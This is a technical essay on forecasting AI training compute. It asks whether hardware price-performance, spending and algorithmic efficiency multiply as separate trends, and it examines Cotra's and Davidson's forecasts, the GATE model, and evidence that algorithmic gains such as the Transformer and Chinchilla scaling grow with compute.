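# Can hardware, spending and algorithmic progress in AI be forecast as separate trends?

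## How three trends are multiplied into one

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. Forecasters use it to estimate how capable future AI systems will be. Most of them build it from three trends: how much computation a dollar buys, how many dollars developers spend, and how little computation the best algorithms need for a given result. They estimate a yearly growth factor for each trend, multiply the three, and project the product forward.

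This procedure treats the factors as separable, meaning that each has the same effect and growth rate whatever the others do. That assumption may not hold, because chip prices respond to demand, companies with larger budgets also fund more research, and some improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs.

### The basic terms

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the model does well on a large body of data, and each step takes a great deal of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,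 Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 FLOP. Chip speeds are also given in FLOP, but per second or per year, so they are easy to confuse with training compute, which is a total.

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), an economic simulation of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates it for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip at the time. The H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and cost about $30,000, so each dollar spent on the chip buys roughly 10^18 FLOP per year. Large training runs get less computation per dollar because thousands of chips also need cooling, electricity and fast links between them.

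Developers pay for all this because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute, size or data. A tenfold increase in training compute tends to bring a predictable improvement, and Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. They add that scaling laws are empirical and may break down outside the range observed so far.

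Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a method needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. For instance, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. The word "algorithmic" is loose, since most estimates also count gains from better training data.

Effective compute combines the amount of physical compute used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. A new model's effective compute is the amount of compute an older reference algorithm would have needed to match it. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with an example in which one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

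### The formula

In symbols,

E = H × S × A

where E is effective compute, H is price-performance in FLOP per dollar, S is the number of dollars spent, and A is the efficiency multiplier, which equals 1 for the reference algorithm. The dollars cancel in H × S and leave FLOP. A is a pure number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log H + log S + log A

So the growth rates add, provided that one expresses them as changes in the logarithm. Yearly multiples, such as "three times a year", multiply.

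*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, reports that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. It also reports that over the last decade, investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3 a year.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10^18 FLOP per dollar, in round numbers. That buys 10^26 FLOP, and with A set to 1, effective compute is also 10^26. A year later the developer spends $250 million at 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar and gets 3.75 × 10^26 FLOP. The methods are now three times as efficient, so A is 3 and effective compute is 1.125 × 10^27, or 11.25 times the starting value. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 times a year as a conservative estimate.

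In base-10 logarithms, the same year's growth is 0.176 + 0.398 + 0.477 = 1.051. Hardware accounts for about 17% of it, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. The largest factor is also the hardest to observe, because prices and budgets are recorded, while A has to be inferred by comparing methods.

Small disagreements about a yearly growth rate become large ones over many years. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 3 after one year and about 59,000 after ten. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that training compute for the largest models grows by a factor of about 5 a year, somewhat faster than the 3.75 in the example.

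Treating the trends as separate lets a forecaster remove one factor and keep the rest. Genewein and colleagues do this for readers who doubt that investment can keep growing. They drop the factor of 2.5 for investment, keep 1.5 for hardware and about 3 for algorithmic gains in running finished models, and conclude that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall by at least a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. This assumes that chip makers and AI researchers would keep up their pace after investment had levelled off.

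### Forecasts built on the product

To turn effective compute into a date, a forecaster needs a threshold T, the effective compute at which AI would reach some level of capability. If the largest training run today has effective compute E₀, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the largest run will reach the threshold in log(T/E₀) / log g years. The threshold is usually a guess that could be off by several orders of magnitude, and the growth factor seems more certain.

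The best-known forecast of this type is Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, using several comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She then projected algorithmic progress, the price of computation and willingness to spend as separate curves, each of which changed at a steady rate before levelling off towards a limit. According to *Biological Anchors*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

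*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the combined effect of Cotra's three curves over 30 years. Algorithms contribute a factor of about 10^3.5, cheaper computation another 10^3.5, and larger budgets 10^6, for a product of 10^13. Most of the budget growth comes from an expected jump from $1 million projects in 2020 to $1 billion projects in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra thus expected nearly half of the total growth to come from money and little more than a quarter from algorithms.

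Davidson's 2023 report kept the definition of effective compute but replaced the fixed curves with an economic model that simulates software research, hardware research and rising spending on training runs. It also allowed for AI systems that speed up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2053 to 2043.

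That post tests both forecasts against growth rates from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. Epoch's figure was 10.7 times, with compute growing 3.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0 times. Reaching a threshold twelve orders of magnitude away would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and about 12 at Epoch's. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson had put at 30% a year, against 200% in Epoch's data. Their projections of spending and chip prices were close. When the forecaster John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers in 2025, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

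Cotra acknowledged that she had studied algorithmic progress less than the other components. Her main source was an experiment by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than they would toward a transformative system.

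*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one. If so, algorithmic progress (A) had no single growth rate for Cotra to look up, which is a more basic problem than setting the rate too low. This is a blogger's interpretation, and estimates of the rate are still disputed, but it suggests that the fault lies in the assumption behind multiplying the trends rather than in Cotra's judgement.

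Later forecasts have kept this format despite its early misses. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* has the same components as Cotra's (investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement) but derives the requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Genewein and colleagues credit the idea of a single growth rate for effective compute to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Their own rate of 10 times a year would multiply effective compute by ten billion if it lasted a decade.

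*GATE* is the most explicit of the current models about where the growth comes from. Its authors write software efficiency as S; in the letters used here, the price of one unit of effective computing capacity is 1/(H × A), and society's stock of effective compute is its physical stock multiplied by A. Hardware efficiency starts out growing at 27.5% a year and software efficiency at 70%. Neither rate is fixed. Each depends on research spending and on how much progress has already taken place:

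growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

Here R is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. Software follows an equation of the same form. With λ at its default value of 0.14, doubling hardware research spending raises the growth rate of H by about 10%. If φ is positive, further gains get harder to find as H rises. Both growth rates also shrink as the technology nears an assumed limit.

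The faster buyers expand the stock of computing hardware, the more they pay for each unit, because factories and specialised equipment take years to build. A forecaster who runs GATE cannot raise investment and leave everything else unchanged, as one can with three fixed growth rates. But the last step is still to multiply by one number, A, whatever the size of the training run. GATE's default threshold for automating all tasks, 10^36.5 effective FLOP, comes from Cotra's report.

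### Where the assumption enters

Multiplying H by S requires no assumptions for a past training run. H is the run's FLOP divided by the dollars spent, S, so H times S equals the FLOP by definition. Forecasters can split the total into other factors, as long as those factors multiply back to it. The comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch's data includes training time as an extra factor, since a cluster of chips that runs for six months performs twice as much computation as the same cluster running for three.

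An identity that holds for the past does not justify projecting its factors separately, because it would hold even if every rise in S pushed H down. Forecasters disagree about whether H and S can be projected separately, and whether the result can then be multiplied by A.

Unlike H and S, A is defined by comparing two algorithms. Let C_old be the compute the reference algorithm needs to reach some level of performance, and C_new the compute the newer algorithm needs to reach the same level. Then A = C_old / C_new at that level. The ratio may differ at other levels.

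A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter explains the point with a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Each algorithm is a rising line, and a better algorithm has its line further to the left. If the lines for an older and a newer algorithm are parallel, the horizontal gap between them is the same everywhere, so one number describes the improvement. If the newer line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows, and a value of A from small experiments will understate the gain in a large run. If the newer line is shallower, that value will overstate the gain.

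Separability can fail in three ways.

- Scale dependence: the size of A depends on the amount of training compute. In experiments that compared the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.
- Hardware dependence: a gain exists only on certain hardware. A method that does its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones speeds up training only on chips with circuits for 8-bit arithmetic.
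- Causal dependence: growth in one factor causes growth or decline in another. If AI companies order chips faster than factories can expand, the price of chips goes up and H falls.

Under causal dependence, the formula still works. Multiplying the true values of H, S and A for 2030 would give the right answer, and the error comes from projecting each value as if the others did not affect it. Under scale dependence or hardware dependence, even knowing all three trends perfectly would not be enough, because the A that researchers measured on one set of machines, at one level of compute, does not apply elsewhere. The formula would need A to be a function, A(C) or A(C, hardware), instead of a number. The GATE model includes causal dependence but not the other two.

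### Why modellers keep the index

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in effective compute, including scale dependence. They write that an innovation might halve the compute needed for a model with 10^5 parameters but cut it tenfold for one with 10^15, a difference that a single index cannot represent.

Another weakness is that a rise in A does not show whether an advance mainly made existing capabilities cheaper or mainly extended them. *GATE* gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. This reproduces the abilities of the best models at much lower cost but contributes less to surpassing them. A new network design may instead open up tasks that were out of reach, with only modest savings on the old ones.

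The index also ignores the order in which calculations have to happen. Much of training can run in parallel on many chips, but each update of an AI model's parameters depends on the one before, so the updates must happen in sequence however many chips are used. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The index leaves out training data, which could make its timelines too short if good data runs out. Erdil and colleagues do not claim to know whether, overall, important thresholds in automation would come earlier or later than the index implies.

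They use effective compute anyway, for several reasons. Better algorithms have clearly improved AI systems, so a model that counted only raw compute would leave out a large source of progress. They argue that few quantities predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for software. AI companies also use the concept in planning. Anthropic, for example, included it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. And researchers understand too little about how cost savings relate to new capabilities to model the two separately.

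That last reason is the most persuasive, because a richer model would not give better forecasts if nobody could estimate its extra parameters. The other reasons are weaker evidence on whether the trends can be forecast separately. Companies may adopt an index because it is convenient for setting thresholds, and its predictive record comes largely from years in which compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency grew together. We can't infer much from that record about a year in which one of them stops growing.

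## Efficiency gains that grow with training compute

The most direct evidence that A depends on the size of a training run comes from experiments that train old and new designs on the same text and compare how much compute each needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used such experiments to trace a decade of efficiency gains to individual inventions. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the remainder to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and to a correction in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. The benefit of both changes grows with training compute.

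If efficiency gains grow with training compute, much of the apparent algorithmic progress results from growth in compute. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM could have widened every year without any new invention, because developers kept training larger Transformers.

### LSTMs and Transformers

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its loss measures how far its predictions are from the actual text, so a lower loss is better.

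An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads text one token at a time, and after each token it updates a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory. Learned components called gates control how much old content stays and how much new content goes in. If a name at the start of a passage matters for a word at the end, some trace of that name has to survive every update in between.

The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention instead of this kind of running memory. At each position in the text, the network calculates a weight for every earlier token and uses the weights to combine information from those tokens, so it can draw directly on a name hundreds of words back.

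A Transformer can also process all the tokens in a training passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to process them one at a time. This makes Transformers much faster on chips that do many calculations in parallel. The comparisons below don't include this advantage, because they measure compute in FLOP, which doesn't depend on speed.

### The compute-equivalent gain as a function

Researchers also call the ratio C_old / C_new, which defines A, the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Most studies report it as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute:

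f(C) = C / C_new(L_old(C))

Here L_old(C) is the loss that the old algorithm reaches with compute C, and C_new(L) is the least compute that the new algorithm needs to reach loss L. To find f(C), one trains the old algorithm with compute C, finds the least compute with which the new algorithm reaches the same loss, and divides C by that amount. If the old algorithm used 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^17, then f(10^18) = 5.

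An improvement is scale-invariant if f has the same value at every C, and scale-dependent if it does not. The function is undefined at any budget where the new algorithm stops improving before it reaches the required loss, because no amount of compute will then give a ratio.

Scaling laws show when f is constant. Suppose each algorithm follows a curve of the form

L = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Substituting the two curves into the definition gives

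f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant that depends on the heights and exponents of the curves. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and f is just the number k. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, f grows with compute for as long as both curves hold. For improvements that follow power laws, then, the question of whether A can be a single number comes down to whether two exponents match.

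### What the small experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model on samples of C4, a large public collection of web text. Their Modern Transformer includes the standard refinements of recent years. Their Retro Transformer is the same model with four refinements undone, which brings it close to the 2017 original. The third is a plain LSTM of the type used before the Transformer. They trained each kind at eight widths, with the Transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 11.2 million.

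Comparisons of this kind are fair only if each design gets suitable settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes of each design, with the same amount of search for every design. They then fitted a trend and used it to set the rate at the other sizes. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it does not memorise a small dataset. The LSTM did better without dropout on web-scale data, with the loss of one small LSTM falling from 6.5 to 5.9.

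To measure the value of a single refinement, they removed or replaced it and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation. Most of the gains were small:

- Networks rescale their internal numbers to keep training stable. Moving this step so that it comes before the attention operation raised efficiency by 87%.
- A simpler version of the same rescaling step added 9%.
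- Changing the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.
- Replacing stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic rule for updating parameters, with a newer rule called AdamW gave a gain of 1.67×.

Even the full move from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer cut the training compute needed by only about a factor of 6 at the smallest scale, where a Transformer trains with roughly 10^15 FLOP. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for less than 10× in total at small scale. From other studies, they estimate that the innovations they did not test, such as better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, add less than another 10×. Some of the numbers taken from those studies are doubtful. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post, points out that the 68% penalty for a bad tokenizer seems to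 come from using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text, a mistake few developers would make. Removing that factor would reduce the small-scale total further.

The ablations also show that gains from different algorithms do not multiply. For one combination of changes, the separately measured gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the changes together gave only 7.9×. For the refinements that separate the Retro Transformer from the Modern one, the product was 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×. This is probably because several of these changes fix overlapping problems. If two changes both make training more stable, the second helps less once the first is in place.

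The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues note that using individual training curves instead of fitted lines would put the gap between the two Transformers at 2.7×, which is still below the product but much closer to it. In either case, multiplying published gains for separate inventions will probably overestimate A. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this by scaling down the separate gains until their product matches the measured combined gain.

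### A steeper curve for the Transformer

The second set of experiments tested whether the gains change with scale. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss any model size reached at each level of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upward. The fitted exponent was −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

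A tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. This small difference has a large effect on the compute needed for bigger improvements. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The measured gap between the two widened in the experiments, from about 6× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4.

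Most other changes left the slope about the same. The Modern and Retro Transformers had nearly parallel curves, and so did Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. A single number describes the efficiency gain from these improvements well, at least at small scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues tested the Modern Transformer's four refinements for scale dependence as a group. If one of them helps more at large scale and another helps less, the two effects could cancel out.

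### One pair of curves, many multipliers

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer give roughly

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200

where C is the LSTM's compute. This formula and the numbers that follow from it are arithmetic from rounded coefficients, and Gundlach and colleagues do not report them in this form.

Take a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use for 2023. It is the trend value for notable models in that year, far below the largest runs of today. If an LSTM has this budget, f is about 365, so a Transformer could match it with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. But one can also give the budget to the Transformer and ask how much compute an LSTM would need to match it. Call the gain g. The LSTM would need g × C, and g must then satisfy

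g = (g × C)^0.28 / 4,200

which gives

g = (C^0.28 / 4,200)^(1/0.72)

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, g is about 3,600. The LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | about 4× | about 6× |
| 10^18 | about 26× | about 90× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | about 365× | about 3,600× |

Both columns describe the same two curves. They differ because the gap between the curves widens as compute grows, and an LSTM that matches a large Transformer is much further along its own curve. If the exponents were equal, the columns would be identical. A claim that Transformers are some number of times more efficient than LSTMs therefore needs to specify a compute budget and which of the two architectures has it.

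The rounding also affects the results, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. A 1% change in the ratio of the two curves' heights changes the first column by about 11% and the second by about 16%.

Because these gains depend on training compute, a developer with only 10^15 FLOP gained a factor of about 6 in efficiency from the Transformer, while developers at the frontier gained far more. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new designs could widen the gap between large and small developers. They also point out that such improvements are hard to recognise in small-scale tests. A future design might do worse than current ones in small experiments but better in large runs, and a laboratory that ran only the small experiments would discard it.

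### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 5.4 times the parameters and use 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should instead each grow by a factor of about 3.2. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, and the two rules are now known as Kaplan scaling and Chinchilla scaling. Later studies traced Kaplan's error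 to small experiments, an incomplete count of parameters and a poorly chosen setting for the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error from a formula instead of measuring it. They start from the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Kaplan's rule sets N and D for a given budget:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

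Putting these values into the loss formula gives the loss of a Kaplan-style run. The compute that a Chinchilla-style run needs for any loss L is

C_Chinchilla(L) = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

and the gain is C divided by that amount.

With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens of text, less than one token per parameter. Its predicted loss under the formula is about 2.22. A Chinchilla-style run can reach the same loss with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 3.7×. With the full budget, the Chinchilla rule would give a model of about 6 billion parameters trained on about 370 billion tokens.

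The gain is about 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, falls to almost nothing between 10^18 and 10^20, and then rises to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7.3× at 10^23, so it does not follow a simple power law. Kaplan's rule was close to the best choice between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and began to waste significant compute only when training runs grew larger. Gundlach and colleagues also give a power-law approximation for large budgets, but it omits the term for model size, which still matters at 10^23 FLOP. At that budget, the approximation gives about 3×, less than half the value from the full formula.

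This history helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs at different sizes. Those runs became affordable as compute grew.

### The reconstructed total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these pieces to estimate how much more efficient language-model training had become by 2023, relative to an LSTM. Their "Kaplan Transformer" is the Retro Transformer with its performance adjusted by formula to reflect Kaplan's allocation. The estimate has halved since the first version. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gave 6,930×, but the latest text of the paper gives 3,360×.

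| Step | First version | Latest text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan Transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Scale-dependent share of the gain, in logarithms | 89% | 88% |

The totals differ slightly from the products of the rows because of rounding. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. In base-10 logarithms, the latest figures are 2.55 for the move to Transformers, 0.57 for the new allocation and 0.41 for everything else, so the first two make up 88% of the sum. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, gives a similar split for 2025 and attributes less than 10% of the improvement to scale-invariant changes.

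The revision changes only the top row, the step that relies most on extrapolation. The conclusion about shares barely changed, because halving a number in the hundreds changes its logarithm only a little. The new total equals an improvement of about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, down from 2.2×. The unexplained part of the 22,000-fold estimate has grown from a factor of about 3 to about 6.5.

The 352× applies if the Transformer has the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It is only coincidentally close to the 365× in the earlier example, where the LSTM has that budget. The more relevant comparison is the 3,600× for a Transformer with that budget. That figure is much larger because it compares the LSTM with a Transformer that already has the right allocation, whereas the table counts the correction to the allocation separately.

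Similarly, the 3.7× gain from the correction assumes that the Kaplan-style run has the budget. If the Chinchilla-style run has it, the gain is about 7×.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the scale-dependent share of efficiency gains may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant gain of at most 2×, but other studies suggest that this gain also grows with compute.

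### The choice of reference algorithm

Forecasters need a growth rate for A, but when improvements depend on scale, that rate depends on the algorithm they measure it against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that all use the same algorithm, a Modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, and differ only in that each uses more training compute than the last.

Efficiency in this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It does not grow when measured against ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts over them is assumed to be a constant 2×. Both results are correct. The growth rate would change from year to year if the baseline were a Transformer with Kaplan's allocation, because the gain over that baseline follows a curve of a different shape.

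The 63% annual growth comes entirely from increased compute and requires no new discoveries. In the fitted curves, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM is proportional to the Transformer's training compute raised to the power 0.39. If training compute grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, the gain grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler version of the problem, in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and make no other algorithmic changes until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage were ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, an estimate of efficiency relative to LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement over those seven years, or about 39% a year, although the algorithm had stayed the same.

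Effective compute measured this way still correctly states how much compute an LSTM would have needed. But a forecast would be wrong to treat the 63% as an independent trend and multiply it by a compute trend that has changed. The growth in A depended on the growth in H × S, so the forecast would keep an improvement that only continued scaling could produce. A rate measured against an old reference also does not measure how quickly developers are improving on the methods they use now. Gundlach and colleagues warn that measured progress against a fixed algorithm can continue indefinitely while current models gain nothing from it.

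Choosing a recent reference algorithm would reduce the problem only temporarily, because any later improvement with a different exponent will bring back the same ambiguity.

### How far the result can be trusted

The main weakness is that the conclusions extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The Gradient Updates post from Epoch AI points out that the training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions reach as far as 10^23. That extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale, and the two curves might bend before they reach it.

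Even if the curves stay straight, the total is very sensitive to their slopes. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the estimate from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The gap is only 0.026, so that change is less than 0.007, and published exponents for Transformers differ by more. Porian and colleagues found values between 0.092 and 0.106 in similar experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. The exponent for an LSTM trained on the same data might shift by a similar amount, which would leave the gap about the same, but nobody has checked this at scale.

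The range of 485× to 35,860× also includes the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Their total is compatible with that estimate, but it would also have been compatible with a much lower one. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the Transformer's advantage would still grow with compute, though more slowly, if the gap were 25% smaller.

Outside estimates at intermediate scales give this some support. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from LSTMs to Transformers at 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP, well above the 6× that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 10^15. The fitted curves give a gain of about 50× if 10^19 FLOP is the LSTM's training compute, and about 220× if it is the Transformer's. So the gain seems to grow between these scales, though perhaps more slowly than the fitted curves imply.

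The LSTMs may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They took most of their settings from a 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters, and they excluded LSTM variants invented after 2018. Their LSTMs had a single layer at every size, while their Transformers became deeper as they grew. One layer did better than two at both ends of the range they tested, but more layers might work better in an LSTM thousands of times larger.

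They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap before. Researchers long believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam, which AdamW builds on, for training Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues showed that the difference is very small with the right settings. If the larger LSTMs were further from their best settings than the smaller ones, poor tuning would look exactly like a lower exponent.

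Another problem is that the total combines two inconsistent scaling laws. The experiments on C4 gave the Transformer an exponent of 0.093, while the formula for the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla gain implies an exponent of about 0.154. The same difference in loss corresponds to a much larger ratio of compute when the exponent is smaller. The 3.7× figure might have been different if the formula had been fitted to the same models as the experiments. This inconsistency affects the division between the two steps more than the conclusion that both depend on scale.

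Data is the largest omission. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, partly because a loss on one dataset is hard to compare with a loss on another. They cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that most common web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in training efficiency, although Li and colleagues claimed a 10× gain for their best dataset. Better data might also change the scaling exponent, which would make it another scale-dependent improvement.

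The Epoch AI post, which gives a personal view and not necessarily the organisation's, attributes a large part of recent progress to better data, especially data generated by one model to train another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds techniques that let models handle longer texts, and argues that the first version explained too much of the historical gain given how much it had left out. The revised total leaves more room for such omissions. The Epoch AI post suggests similar experiments at larger scales that also include changes in data. These would test both the fitted slopes and the unexplained factor of 6.5.

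## Which other improvements depend on scale

The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM matters to forecasters because researchers have found that the gains from several other improvements also change with scale. Mixture-of-experts designs seem to help slightly more as training runs grow. New methods of updating a network's parameters lose most of their advantage in larger models, and heavy filtering of training data may eventually do harm as scale increases. Few improvements have given the same gain over a wide range of compute.

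### The older dispute over exponents

Researchers disagree about whether changing the architecture can alter the scaling exponent, and so whether the gain from the change can depend on scale. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that better designs lowered the error but hardly changed the rate at which it fell with scale. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that the exponent does depend on the architecture. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites Droppo and Elibol for the finding that LSTMs are more efficient than Transformers in small runs. If so, the scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers cross, which they could not do if they had the same exponent and the same irreducible loss.

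Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers varied. Hestness and Bansal and their colleagues measured how error falls with more training data, whereas a compute-equivalent gain depends on how loss falls with more compute.

A small change in the exponent can also matter. If an old method had an exponent of 0.067 and a new one had 0.070, most researchers would call them equal, given noisy measurements. But the gain from the new method would grow in proportion to C^0.04, where C is compute, or about 1.6-fold over five orders of magnitude. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the Transformer (0.067 and 0.093), the gain grows about 25-fold over the same range. The older studies are therefore good evidence that most redesigns do not change the exponent much, but they cannot rule out gains that grow slowly with scale.

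### Mixture-of-experts

Most parameters in a dense Transformer sit in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from other tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of these layers with several parallel versions, called experts. A small component called a router picks one or a few experts for each token, and the others stay idle. A layer with 64 full-sized experts, one of them active, has about 64 times as many parameters as the layer it replaces but needs almost the same amount of arithmetic per token. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a single token.

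Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, found that routing inputs among experts helped at every model size they tested, but that the benefit shrank as models grew. They trained 168 models on the same 130 billion tokens. Some were dense models for comparison, and the rest used one of three routing methods, with 2 to 512 experts and up to 200 billion total parameters per model.

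They first tried a separable formula, in which model size and the number of experts each contribute a factor of their own. It was too optimistic about large models with many experts, and some of its predictions missed the measured loss by more than 0.2. Adding a term for the interaction fixed most of this:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

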